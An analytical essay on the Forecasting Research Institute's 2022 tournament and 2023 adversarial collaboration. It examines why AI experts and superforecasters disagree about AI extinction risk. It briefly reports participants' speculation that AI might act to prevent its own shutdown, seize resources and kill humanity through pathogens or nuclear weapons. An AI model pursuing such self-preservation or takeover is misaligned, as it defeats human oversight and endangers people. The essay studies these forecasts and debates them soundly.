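# Superforecasters, domain experts and AI extinction: does the disagreement show worst-case reasoning?

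## Possibilistic reasoning and why forecasts can test for it

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and superforecasters (generalists with a record of unusually accurate forecasts) how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100. The median estimate was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters, and months of debate barely changed either group's estimates.

Some critics of AI risk would attribute the gap between the two groups' medians to possibilistic reasoning, or possibilism, which means judging a danger by its worst possible outcome instead of by its probability. On their account, the experts can describe a way for AI to kill everyone, find no impossible step in it, and give a probability based more on that story than on the evidence. But the superforecasters may instead have known too little about AI, or the two groups may have started from different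 assumptions about how the world usually changes. We can't distinguish between these explanations from the medians alone. Observing how people respond to new information and arguments might help, but only if "possibilistic" is clearly defined, since it has several meanings in ordinary use.

### Clarke and Furedi on worst cases

Lee Clarke, a sociologist of disasters at Rutgers University, thinks people should do more possibilistic, or worst-case, thinking. In *Worst Cases*, Clarke (2005) complains that modern societies treat probabilistic thinking as reason itself, so anyone who worries about a plane crash or a reactor meltdown looks irrational because the odds are low. Worst-case thinking starts with consequences, such as what would follow if the power grid went down for six months. In *An Interview with Lee Clarke*, he says that air passengers board because they know a crash is extremely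 unlikely, but they also know what happens if the aircraft gets into serious trouble at thirty thousand feet. He thinks it is reasonable to worry about both the odds and the consequences. He also gives the example of life insurance, which people buy without expecting to die that day.

Clarke argues in the same book that people need probabilities but should not concentrate on them so hard that they forget the possibilities. In a later article, *Possibilistic thinking* (2008), he adds the statistical argument that large disasters happen too rarely to give a meaningful distribution of events, which leaves little basis for calculating their odds. There he offers possibilistic thinking as a complement to probabilistic thinking, to bring out consequences without ignoring likelihood.

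Frank Furedi, a sociologist at the University of Kent, disagrees. He thinks possibilistic reasoning reflects a loss of confidence in knowledge, and he doubts that people who use it keep considering likelihood for long. In *Precautionary Culture and the Rise of Possibilistic Risk Assessment* (2009), he objects that in practice "what can possibly go wrong is equated with what is likely to happen". His main example is the run-up to the Iraq war. When a reporter asked Donald Rumsfeld, then US defence secretary, for evidence that Iraq was supplying terrorists with weapons of mass destruction, Rumsfeld replied that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence. Furedi complains that the missing evidence then became a clue to a hidden threat, and so a reason to act quickly. He makes a similar complaint about the millennium bug, the date fault that some people expected to stop banks, air traffic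 and power stations on 1 January 2000. That example is weaker, because programmers spent years repairing code beforehand and nobody can say how the unrepaired systems would have behaved.

Scholars of international security call the wider pattern threat inflation, which means presenting a danger as larger or more urgent than a disinterested look at the evidence would support. Critics of AI extinction warnings make the same charge, arguing that the warnings rely on the size of the imagined harm rather than on signs that it is coming.

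### What the word covers

Clarke's air passenger estimates the odds of a crash correctly but still thinks about falling. The officials in Furedi's account either have no estimate of the odds or have one that fear has raised. These three habits need separate names, because forecasts can provide some evidence about one of them and very little about the others.

Sometimes the argument contains no probability at all. Sven Ove Hansson, a philosopher at Sweden's Royal Institute of Technology, calls this a mere possibility argument. In *Great Uncertainty About Small Things* (Hansson 2005), he gives it this form: A can lead to B; B should not come about; so A should not come about either. He does not think such arguments are always bad. Suppose a visitor to an arms factory picks up a newly finished pistol, puts it to his head for fun and prepares to pull the trigger. If a bystander says the pistol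 could be loaded, it would be sensible to listen, even though nobody has any reason to think it is.

Mere possibility arguments are too easy to make. Hansson observes that almost any action might set off a social conflict that ends in a war, and so might doing nothing. He therefore proposes two checks. The first is whether the same action could just as plausibly have an opposite effect that matters at least as much. For example, brain implants might let someone control another person's behaviour, but they might also let disabled people use their limbs again. The second is whether the harm is just as plausible without the action. Critics of nanotechnology warned of a "nano divide" between people with access to it and people without, but Hansson replies that any useful new technology could produce such a divide.

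A forecasting question ends this sort of argument because anyone who has to enter a percentage must say how likely an outcome is, not only that it can happen. Hansson describes the same step in ordinary conversation. One speaker says that cigarettes can kill, and the other answers that newspapers say the same of eggs, meat and milk. The first then gives a frequency that can be checked against evidence, saying that about half of smokers die prematurely because they smoke.

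Asking for a number does not guarantee a good one, however. People judge how common something is partly by how easily examples come to mind (the availability heuristic). Sunstein (2002), in *Probability Neglect*, reviews research indicating that seeing a house on fire probably raises a person's estimate of the chance of fire more than reading about one does. Purchases of earthquake insurance jump after an earthquake and then decline as the memory fades, even though forgetting does not reduce the risk. Sunstein and Zeckhauser (2010), in *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities*, report that people offered more for flight insurance against losses from terrorism than for insurance against losses from all causes. Since all causes include terrorism, no consistent set of probabilities supports those prices. If vivid scenarios of AI takeover affect experts in a similar way, the experts'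 percentages are too high, and this kind of inflated probability is the version of the worst-case reasoning charge that matters most here.

Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar, is better known for another idea, probability neglect, which is easily confused with possibilistic reasoning. Probability neglect concerns how people use a probability once they have it. When a bad outcome stirs strong emotion, they focus on the outcome and largely ignore its likelihood. In the experiment that both works rely on, the psychologists Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee asked people what they would pay to avoid a study with some chance of a painful but harmless electric shock. The median person offered $7 to avoid a 1% chance of the shock and $10 to avoid a 99% chance. When the risk was a $20 penalty instead, the median offers were $1 and $18.

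The experimenters had told these participants the odds of a shock, so their mistake was in how much weight they gave the odds. Sunstein and Zeckhauser found something similar when they asked Harvard law students what they would pay to remove a cancer risk from drinking water. When the disease was described plainly, the average offer was about $59 for a risk of one in a million and $241 for a risk of one in 100,000. When the same disease was described gruesomely, the offers were $211 and $250. The groups were small, but the pattern fits the shock experiment. These results are good evidence that dread distorts spending and regulation, but only indirect evidence that it distorts forecasts.

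A person may also set the probability aside on purpose, accepting that a catastrophe is unlikely but still planning around the worst case, as Clarke's insurance buyer does. Decision theorists call the strictest version maximin, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Sunstein, who criticizes worst-case panics, allows that maximin may be sensible when people cannot assign probabilities at all. Even without maximin, a small probability can justify substantial precaution when the loss is large enough. The superforecasters' 0.38% estimate comes to roughly 30 million expected deaths in a world population of about eight billion, counting only people alive today. A superforecaster could be completely confident in the 0.38% estimate and still want strict controls on AI.

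Inflating the probability is the only one of these habits that makes a forecast inaccurate. Someone who argues only that an outcome is possible gives no forecast that could be wrong. A worst-case rule is about how to act, so a careful forecaster can follow one and still give an accurate number. When a critic calls an AI expert's 3% possibilistic, then, the question is whether the number is too high because the scenario is vivid, not whether the expert also favours precaution.

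A high number can also mislead because of vocabulary. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (2026), Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology describes a six-sided die with only three faces visible, one with a star and two blank. The evidence guarantees only one star in six faces, so confidence in a star is 1/6. Judging by the visible faces, the probability is 1/3. Up to four faces could have stars, so the plausibility of a star (what remains after subtracting the evidence against it) is 4/6. Lohn suggests that some of the disagreement over AI may come from people giving one of these measures when asked for another.

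Lohn's arithmetic shows that the same probability can go with very different plausibilities. If C is the certainty that a catastrophe will happen and N is the certainty that it will not, the remainder, 1−(C+N), is ignorance. Lohn takes the probability to be C/(C+N) and the plausibility to be 1−N. A person with C = 0.25 and N = 0.75 gives a probability of 25% and a plausibility of 25%. A person with C = 0.001 and N = 0.003 also gives a probability of 25%, but a plausibility of 99.7%, because almost everything is unknown. Not every statistician would accept a formula that lets so little evidence determine the probability. Even so, a respondent who reports plausibility as a probability will look exactly like one who has been carried away by their imagination. Lohn proposes asking people separately how strong the evidence is for the outcome and how strong it is against.

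### Superforecasters, domain experts and structured disagreement

The psychologist Philip Tetlock and his colleagues used the term "superforecasters" for the most accurate participants in a series of forecasting tournaments that a US intelligence research agency funded from 2011. Participants assigned probabilities to events such as elections, treaties and price movements, and the organisers scored the forecasts against what happened. Superforecasters are generalists, and most of the questions that earned them their reputation resolved within two years. In the institute's studies, domain experts are people recruited for their knowledge of a particular risk, such as AI, nuclear war or pandemics. Many of them have no comparable forecasting record.

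Neither credential transfers easily to forecasting extinction by 2100. Tournaments are good at tracking short-run events that anyone can check, as *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* acknowledges, but that helps with long-run catastrophes only if the short-run events are their precursors. Waiting for the outcome won't settle much either. If AI causes extinction, nobody will be left to score the forecasts. If humanity reaches 2100, the superforecasters will have given that outcome a probability of 99.62% and the experts 97%, so survival would favour the superforecasters by a factor of only about 1.03. Finding out which group reasoned badly therefore requires examining how each group reasoned.

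The psychologist Daniel Kahneman promoted adversarial collaboration as an alternative to the usual exchange of hostile papers. *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*, by Mellers, Yuan and colleagues, describes it as a method in which opposing scientists jointly design decisive tests. In stricter versions, they also state in advance what evidence would change their minds. Ideally, each theory yields a prediction for each experiment. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, which came out of one such project on consciousness, warns that collaborators looking for tests on which every side can commit to a prediction may settle on something peripheral to their disagreement. Forecasters run the same risk if they want an answer about 2100 within a few years.

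The Forecasting Research Institute used both formats. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (the tournament), held from June to October 2022, paid for accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. The institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes the follow-up in April and May 2023 (the collaboration), which brought together 22 people who disagreed sharply about AI.

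### What each explanation predicts

The Forecasting Research Institute did not design either study to test for possibilism. It ran the tournament to learn whether people with opposing views could persuade each other and whether short-range accuracy goes along with particular long-range forecasts, according to its *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. The collaboration looked for the sources of disagreement about AI in general. Nobody measured how vividly the participants pictured a catastrophe. Any verdict on possibilism is therefore an inference from data the institute gathered for other reasons, and it depends on what we would expect to see if each explanation were true.

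If inflated probabilities explain the gap, people should give higher estimates for disasters that are easy to picture than for dull ones with equal evidence behind them. In the clearest cases, they should make the flight-insurance buyers' mistake and rate one dramatic route to extinction as more likely than all routes together. The same people should also give high estimates for engineered pandemics, nuclear war and other kinds of harm, since a person who mistakes the conceivable for the likely has no obvious reason to do so only with AI. This last prediction is less strict, because someone who has spent ten years thinking about AI may vividly imagine only AI disasters. High estimates for every risk would therefore support this explanation more strongly than high estimates for AI alone would count against it.

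Contrary evidence should also do little to lower inflated estimates, since evidence did not produce them. Discussion might even raise them. Sunstein and Zeckhauser cite research in which discussing a low-probability risk made people more concerned about it, even when the discussion was mostly credible reassurance. If that happens with extinction, months of argument should have left superforecasters more worried as well.

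If the superforecasters instead gave lower estimates because they knew less about AI, they should have raised those estimates as they learned more, and those who learned most should have raised them most. The experts would have had no reason to lower theirs. The journalist Dylan Matthews made this argument about the collaboration. He reasoned that if the gap came from differences in information, so much exposure to new material and opposing views should have changed people's estimates more than it did. The inference is sound if we assume that a few weeks of reading can teach what a specialist has learned over years.

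If the groups start from different assumptions, neither should change its estimates much, even when each can state the other's argument fairly. But a failure to change is weak evidence for this explanation, because it is what usually happens. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of the surveyed scholars who had worked with their opponents reported that beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift and 41% said it was complicated. Experts with inflated probabilities would also keep their estimates. People with different assumptions should differ from them in that they understand the opposing case, can say which premise they reject, and can name in advance an event that would change their estimate.

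## The 2022 tournament: estimates, debate and who took part

In the summer of 2021, when Philip Tetlock and the economist Ezra Karger applied for money to run the tournament, most published estimates of extinction risk came from individuals. The best known were in a table in *The Precipice*, a 2020 book by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, research director at the Forecasting Research Institute, said he and Tetlock wanted to know whether other experts would give numbers like Ord's, and whether people with a record of accurate forecasts would agree with them.

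The organisers spent about six months on definitions, because earlier writers had used "AI risk" to mean anything from annoyance to extinction. They defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. They counted any fall in the human population to below 5,000 as extinction.

### From private forecasts to mixed teams

The tournament had 169 participants, of whom 89 were superforecasters and 80 were experts. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives the two counts the other way round, but she also lists answers from 88 superforecasters, so there can't have been only 80. About 30 of the experts specialised in AI, and most of the rest worked on nuclear weapons, biological threats or existential risk in general.

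Everyone had to estimate the chance of catastrophe and extinction from several sources by 2030, 2050 and 2100. They also answered a random selection from 45 shorter-run questions, such as how much money developers would spend on the largest AI training run. The forecasting went in four stages:

1. Each participant forecast alone, before seeing anyone else's numbers.
2. Superforecasters worked in teams with other superforecasters, and experts in teams with experts from all the fields. They discussed the questions and revised their forecasts.
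3. The organisers merged the teams, so that superforecasters and experts argued with each other, and asked for revised forecasts again.
4. Each team looked at the other teams' forecasts, and its members made their last changes.

Participants had to explain their numbers in writing at every stage, and they wrote more than five million words in total. Teammates voted on whose comments and explanations were most useful, and the institute paid the winners cash prizes.

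### Paying for forecasts about 2100

For the short-run questions, the institute set money aside to pay bonuses for accuracy in 2024 and 2030. It used a proper scoring rule, which gives forecasters their best expected result when they report what they believe. The Brier score, a common example, is a penalty of (p − o)², where p is the forecast and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who believes the probability is q but reports p has an expected penalty of q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which simplifies to q(1 − q) + (p − q)². The choice of p affects only the second term, which is zero when p equals q.

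Such a rule is of little use for extinction by 2100, because few people will work harder now for a small bonus so far in the future. The Brier penalty also changes very little with errors among small probabilities. A participant who believed 0.38% and reported 3% would raise their expected penalty by less than 0.0007 on a scale from 0 to 1.

For the long-run questions, the institute therefore used reciprocal scoring. Participants gave their own estimate, then predicted what the superforecasters and the experts would say. The institute scored those predictions against the answers of groups whose forecasts the participants couldn't see. The idea is that if someone expects a group to get close to the truth, their best prediction of the group's answer is their own best estimate of the truth.

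This depends heavily on the group. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that a person paid to predict a random New Yorker's answer to a hard question might sensibly say 50%, whatever they believed. He and his colleagues had tested the method on 1,500 members of the public, using short-run questions whose answers they could check. They offered 500 people no reward for accuracy, paid 500 under a proper scoring rule, and paid 500 for predicting what superforecasters would say. The two paid groups did about equally well, and both did better than the unpaid group.

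Reciprocal scoring cannot reward knowledge that the other group lacks and won't acquire. An AI researcher who is sure that superforecasters have overlooked something important scores best by predicting the superforecasters' answer, even though the researcher thinks it is wrong. This is a serious limitation in a dispute where one side may know more.

The published medians mostly avoid this problem because they come from participants' own estimates. But the institute paid nothing for the accuracy of those estimates, so no payment depended directly on whether a participant's own figure for 2100 was 3% or 0.38%. Hadshar describes the long-run forecasts as incentivised, although the money was for predicting other people's answers.

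### The estimates

These are the median estimates for AI that Hadshar reports, from 88 superforecasters and 29 or 30 AI experts:

| Outcome and group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe, AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction, AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

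The ratio between the two groups' estimates was largest for the near future. The experts' median probability of extinction was 200 times the superforecasters' for 2030, about 37 times for 2050 and about eight times for 2100. In percentage points, the gap was smallest for 2030, because both groups thought extinction by then extremely unlikely, and largest for 2100. Which comparison matters depends on the decision. An eightfold difference in probability means an eightfold difference in expected deaths. But a government that wants to keep the risk of an AI catastrophe below 5% mainly needs to know whether the risk is above that limit, as the experts' estimate of 12% is, or below it, as the superforecasters' 2.13% is.

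Most of the disagreement about extinction comes from disagreement about whether AI would cause a catastrophe that kills 10% of humanity. Dividing each group's median estimate for extinction by its median for catastrophe suggests that experts thought about a quarter of AI catastrophes would end in extinction, and superforecasters a little under a fifth. This is rough, because the median person on one question may not be the median person on the other. Still, it counts somewhat against the idea that the experts were swayed by stories in which everyone dies. The superforecasters also thought an AI catastrophe was far more likely to lead to extinction than a nuclear one. They gave nuclear catastrophe a 4% chance, almost twice their figure for AI, but nuclear extinction only 0.074%.

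The median expert gave a 20% chance of catastrophe from any cause by 2100 and a 6% chance of extinction, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. The median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. People with high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for pandemics and nuclear war.

The groups agreed about extinction from causes outside human control, such as asteroids, which both put at about 0.004%. Karger had wondered beforehand whether experts would be more worried about everything, and he takes this result as evidence that they weren't. However, asteroid strikes have a long record from which anyone can estimate a rate. With that record to consult, both people who let their imagination inflate probabilities and people who start from different assumptions about how the world changes might still give sensible numbers.

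The superforecasters took AI risk seriously despite their low estimates. After the tournament, the institute asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000 and 100 new researchers among different risks. Both groups gave AI the largest share of each. When asked to divide $50 billion in a world that spent nothing on any of these risks, the superforecasters put AI second, after nuclear weapons.

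### How far the forecasts moved

In the first stage, before any discussion, the AI experts' median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 was 6% and the superforecasters' was 0.5%. By the end, these had fallen to 3% and 0.38%. The gap shrank from 5.5 percentage points to about 2.6, and the ratio between the groups fell from 12 to 8. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the convergence would be statistically significant if the forecasts were independent. But the forecasters had spent months arguing in the same teams, so their forecasts were not independent, and news about AI safety may also have affected the experts. He concluded that there wasn't much convergence.

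A fall by half in the median is still noticeable. The superforecasters' estimates fell slightly, even though learning what they had been missing and the alarming effect of discussion should both have raised them.

Hadshar summarises the arguments in the teams' written explanations. Worried participants argued that AI systems might act first to prevent a shutdown, or use up resources that people need to live. They named engineered pathogens, nuclear weapons and attacks on supply chains as possible means, and pointed out that an AI might need to succeed only once. Sceptics replied that killing everyone would be extremely difficult, since millions of people live in remote places and an AI would gain little by hunting them down. They also expected people to defend themselves and to keep AI away from critical systems. They were more confident than worried participants that scaling laws, the observed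 tendency of AI models to improve predictably with more computing power and data, would stop holding.

Some exchanges were unproductive. Karger recalled an expert who based a forecast on Ord's book and a superforecaster who replied that the book was one philosopher's opinion, not evidence. Other exchanges changed people's minds, sometimes for reasons that a critic of worst-case thinking would dislike. One superforecaster raised his estimate of extinction from causes outside human control from 0.01% to 2% after someone pointed out that an alien invasion would count.

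Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) write in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, the peer-reviewed account of the tournament, that the lack of movement would be puzzling if participants were ideal Bayesians, who revise their beliefs by exactly as much as the evidence warrants. They find it less puzzling if people look for evidence that confirms their views, especially when nobody will check the forecast for decades. In support, they report that the strongest believers in AI risk gave unusually extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future. These believers also overestimated other people's long-range AI forecasts.

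The first finding is weak evidence of bias, because anyone who expects AI to become dangerous only once it is much more capable will give ordinary forecasts for 2024 and alarming ones for 2100. The second is stronger evidence, because the question had a right answer and the believers erred in a particular direction. But the question was about other people's opinions, which they could have misjudged while being right about AI.

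### Good predictors of other people gave lower estimates

Participants who did well at reciprocal scoring tended to give lower risk estimates. Hadshar reports the medians for the top fifth of each group. Among the 16 best-scoring superforecasters, the median for AI extinction by 2100 was 0.088%, compared with 0.38% for all superforecasters. Among the five best-scoring AI experts, it was 0.24%, compared with 3% for all AI experts. For AI catastrophe, the medians were 1.82% for the top superforecasters and 3% for the top experts.

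These results favour the low estimates if people who are better at predicting other people are also better at predicting the world. There is some evidence of such a link for short-range questions, but none yet for questions about 2100. The two groups were about equally accurate on the short-range questions that had resolved by 2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute.

Another explanation for the superforecasters' better scores is that they form a small community and have spent years discussing forecasts with each other. They were better than the experts at predicting other superforecasters' answers, but no better at predicting the experts' answers.

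Projection may also explain part of the pattern, since people often assume that others think roughly as they do. An expert who put the risk at 20% and expected others to be nearly as worried would score badly whether or not 20% was right, while an expert who put it at 0.3% would score well without any special insight. This could explain why the five top experts had such low estimates, although five people are too few to support a firm conclusion. It explains the top superforecasters' estimates less well, because those were well below their own group's median.

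### Who counted as an AI expert

The institute recruited experts by writing to academic labs, companies and think tanks, and by asking its contacts to pass on the invitation. About 500 people applied. Two analysts sorted the applicants by publications and work history, and a third person settled disagreements. Karger calls the result a convenience sample, meaning a group of people who were available and willing, who may not represent the field.

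That leaves open what sort of AI experts they were. One superforecaster wrote afterwards that he hadn't noticed anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning, though he had dealt with only a small fraction of the 169 participants. He thought the organisers had picked people with respectable publications related to catastrophic risks. If he was right, many of the "AI experts" were experts on the dangers of AI, and people who choose to study a danger are likely to have already thought it serious. Their median estimate could then be higher than that of AI researchers in general, even if none of them had confused what is possible with what is probable.

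Karger's main reply is that the experts' estimates were close to those in earlier surveys of experts. But he accepts much of the criticism, and told Rodriguez and Harris that he would have preferred to sample from a defined population. Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts had done this by starting from a list of computer science authors.

A related complaint is that many of the experts had ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to choose the most valuable causes. Concern about AI extinction is common in the movement. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement pointed out that about 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. These ties may well have raised the experts' median, but these percentages can't show by how much. A better measure would compare experts in the same field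 with and without such ties.

The experts were not simply repeating the movement's best-known numbers. Ord, one of its founders, had put existential catastrophe from AI at 10% by 2120, while the experts' median for extinction was 3%. His definition is broader and his deadline later, so his figure should be somewhat higher. But his figure for nuclear war was lower, at 0.1%, than the 0.55% the nuclear experts gave for extinction alone.

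People who stayed away may also have affected the results. Karger suspects some of the most worried experts were too busy working on the risks to spend about 50 hours forecasting them. Three superforecasters told him they didn't want to take part because they thought the experts were wrong and the dangers weren't real. Both absences would make the gap between the two groups look smaller than it is, because the tournament would be missing high estimates from experts and low ones from superforecasters.

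Another commenter on the announcement suggested a bias in the opposite direction. Joining a months-long forecasting tournament is normal for a superforecaster but odd for a busy academic, so the experts who joined may have been unusually open to strange ideas, including the idea that AI will kill everyone. The commenter proposed giving participants personality tests and recruiting university researchers from unrelated fields for comparison.

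The small number of AI experts also raises a statistical question. Readers of the institute's 2023 report noticed that its 95% confidence intervals for total extinction risk were quite narrow, with the upper end for superforecasters only about twice the lower end. These intervals measure uncertainty about the group's median, not how uncertain each forecaster was or how uncertain anyone should be about 2100. Karger also warns against assuming that the true risk lies between the two groups' estimates, because both could be too high or both too low.

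In 2024 The Unjournal, an organisation that commissions public reviews of research, published two reviews of the 2023 report, *Evaluation 1 of "Forecasting Existential Risks"* and *Evaluation 2 of "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. It later used an AI model, Claude 4.5, to compare the report with the version in the *International Journal of Forecasting*. According to that comparison, some revisions might reflect the reviewers' comments, but the journal version did not include the further statistical measures and inference they had suggested.

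### Dropouts and comment threads

About 19% of the superforecasters and 51% of the experts dropped out. Karger considers this a big problem for measuring how far people changed their minds. He is less worried about the final medians, because those who stayed changed their forecasts little, and he thinks those who left would have done the same. But when half of a group leaves, its median can change even if nobody changes their mind, so the fall in the experts' median from 6% to 3% is weak evidence of persuasion.

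Social pressure could also have contributed to the fall. Superforecasters outnumbered AI experts by about three to one on the AI extinction question, so an expert in a mixed team would often have been arguing against a majority.

Many participants thought the discussion was poor. One participant, Damien Laird, doubted that people could properly discuss such complicated subjects in written comment threads, replying hours or days apart. He repeatedly wanted to set up calls to identify the assumptions behind a disagreement, but recognised that calls would have been harder to organise and left the researchers with less text to analyse.

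In a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, another participant described losing motivation. The participant had spent around 90 minutes on one initial forecast about pandemics. Teammates often took more than a week to give feedback, and by then the participant had forgotten the details. Other people's notes seemed hastily written. The team had about a dozen members, mostly anonymous usernames, and the participant thought groups of three to five would have worked better.

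Karger followed the discussions as they happened and agrees that the quality varied. Some were excellent, and others reminded him of "two 10-year-olds arguing about something they didn't really understand". He replies that critics can always say people should have spent longer on a question, and that experts and superforecasters engaged more with this tournament than with any earlier study of these risks. But he told Rodriguez and Harris that he would now ask fewer questions and give the debates more structure.

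Participants in the tournament had to divide their attention among dozens of questions, so they may never have reached the arguments that would have changed their minds. Their continued disagreement is therefore poor evidence that no argument would have changed the experts' estimates, or that the superforecasters had heard the experts' case and rejected it.

### Percentages, odds and very small numbers

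The institute also surveyed several hundred members of the public, recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Their median estimates were a 2% chance of extinction from AI by 2100 and a 5% chance of extinction from any cause by then, which put them between the superforecasters and the experts.

The researchers then showed the same people eight or ten events with known low probabilities and asked for their estimates again, this time as odds in the form "1 in X". The median for AI extinction fell by a factor of 600,000, from 2% (1 in 50) to 1 in 30 million, although the respondents had learned nothing new about AI. The median for extinction from any cause fell to 1 in 15 million.

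Karger doesn't think the lower numbers are necessarily better. When the researchers removed the rarest events from the list, several people chose the new lowest figure. They may have meant only that extinction was very unlikely, and picked the number that seemed to express that. The second survey also changed both the form of the answer and the examples beside it. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement proposed separating the effects of these changes by giving some people very rare events in percentages and others only fairly common events in odds.

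Examples can raise an estimate as well as lower it. During the interview, Karger asked Luisa Rodriguez how likely a person in the United States is to die from a bee or wasp sting, and she guessed less than one in a million. When he told her that the figure for lightning was around 1 in 300,000, she changed her answer to 1 in 70,000. He said the right answer was about 1 in 50,000. The comparison helped in that case, but there are records of deaths from stings and none of extinctions caused by AI.

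The survey result raises the possibility that the tournament's estimates are too high because of how people use percentages, rather than because of vivid scenarios. People mostly encounter percentages between 5% and 95%, so 1% may feel like the natural way to say "hardly any chance". An institute employee, commenting in a personal capacity, expected this to matter less in the tournament than in the public survey, because most of the experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. A critic answered that even a much smaller effect would be enormous. If the public's estimates fell by a factor of 600,000, the experts' could fall by a factor of 1,000 and the employee would still be right.

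Some evidence supports the employee's side. The percentage format did not stop either group from giving very small estimates. Both groups put extinction from causes outside human control at about 1 in 25,000, and the superforecasters put AI extinction by 2030 at one in a million.

A general inflation of small probabilities would not explain why the groups disagreed either. If answering in percentages had raised everyone's estimate by the same factor, the experts' estimate would still be eight times the superforecasters'. The format could have created part of the gap only if it affected experts more than superforecasters. This is plausible because superforecasters have more practice with probabilities. Repeating the experiment with both groups would test this, but in September 2024 Karger said the institute had not yet done so.

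## The follow-up collaboration: 22 participants and two months of debate

The institute designed its follow-up study partly to test whether poor debate explained the lack of agreement in the tournament. Twenty-two people focused only on AI for eight weeks in April and May 2023. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues published the results in March 2024 as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, and a peer-reviewed version appeared in *Risk Analysis* in December 2025.

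### Choosing the two sides

The institute invited 11 people who had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in the tournament, and whose written explanations had impressed its staff or other participants. Nine were superforecasters and two were domain experts. They became the skeptic group, although some thought the name was misleading. One, under the alias Gus in the published results, wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk".

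The concerned group had 11 members, all of whom the institute expected to put the chance of an AI catastrophe above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study, recommended the first candidates. The institute then looked more widely for AI safety researchers and for generalists who knew a lot about AI, including people at the research organisations Rethink Priorities and Epoch. It wanted participants who could explain the worried view clearly. Several also had good public records of short-run forecasting, so both groups included skilled forecasters.

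These groups do not represent experts and superforecasters in general. The tournament's AI experts had a median of 3% for extinction, while the concerned group started with a median of 25% for existential catastrophe. Existential catastrophe is a somewhat broader outcome, but much of the difference is probably because the institute sought out worried people. The gap between the two groups is largely due to recruitment, so it is not a good estimate of the gap between AI experts and superforecasters as a whole.

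Recruitment did not separate the sides perfectly either. Two skeptics began at 3% and 1.5%, and three concerned participants began at 10%, 9% and 4%, so the most worried skeptic was only one percentage point below the least worried concerned participant.

### What counted as an existential catastrophe

Participants forecast the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning either human extinction or an "unrecoverable collapse". In an unrecoverable collapse, world output would stay below $1 trillion a year in 2022 dollars, or the human population would stay below one million. In either case, this had to begin before 2100 and last continuously for at least a million years.

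A fall to 4,000 people followed by a recovery would count as extinction under the tournament's 5,000-person threshold, but not as an existential catastrophe under the collaboration's rules. A population that stayed at 500,000 for a million years would count only in the collaboration. Everyone choosing to become a digital being would not count, even though no biological humans would remain.

The test for whether AI caused a catastrophe was broad. More than 80% of a panel of Open Philanthropy researchers would have to believe that the catastrophe would not have happened without developments in AI after 2022. Half the panel would come from the foundation's work on global health and wellbeing and half from its work on long-run risks. A skeptic with the alias Blake pointed out that a nuclear war would probably count if AI had led to it by shifting the balance of power. Blake expected AI to be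 so widespread by 2100 that few disasters short of an asteroid strike would happen without it.

Details of the definition changed some forecasts. One skeptic raised their estimate after noticing that a disaster before 2100 would count even if the survivors took another century to die out. The same person later lowered it from 0.3% to 0.2% after working out that output below $1 trillion meant the economy would have to shrink by more than 99% and at least 85% of the population would have to die.

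A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study objected that the definition covered only about a quarter of the existential catastrophes the commenter expected from AI. In the commenter's typical scenario, AI systems take control of the world while the economy grows rapidly and some humans survive. The institute's staff replied that they had wanted a definition closer to Toby Ord's, which includes the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, but could not find a satisfactory way to judge whether that had happened. Their advisers on the concerned side had thought extinction and collapse would cover enough.

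As a check, the institute also asked for the probability that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The median was 32% in the concerned group and 1% among the skeptics. The skeptics thought this was much more likely than an existential catastrophe, but the medians still differed by a factor of 32. Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that the groups disagree about more than whether a few people would survive.

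### Eight weeks of work

The institute asked for three to ten hours a week and paid participants by the hour. The median skeptic worked for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31. Part of the difference came from extra preparation, but the skeptics also chose to spend longer on their forecasts and explanations.

To prepare, the skeptics read *The Most Important Century*, an essay series by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, and other material on AI risk that the foundation's staff recommended. Most of them also attended three one-hour question sessions with specialists from the AI company DeepMind, the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, and Open Philanthropy. Rosenberg and colleagues do not mention a comparable list of skeptical writing for the concerned group.

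Most of the debate took place on an online forum. Moderators opened discussions on the main points of disagreement, stepped in when an exchange became combative, and sometimes joined the argument. Blake asked why an AI that could live forever would hurry to kill everyone when it could sterilise humanity slowly. A moderator answered, while admitting that this was speculation, that the universe is expanding, so some resources move out of reach every year. The moderator added that people who had built one such AI might build a rival to it. This gave Blake a fuller version of the worried side's case, but a neutral moderator would normally have let that side make it.

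Every two weeks, each participant also had a video call with someone from the other group. Each had to summarise the other's view, and then they looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change their estimates of the risk. Staff moderated about 35 of these one-hour calls. Damien Laird had wanted calls like these in the tournament.

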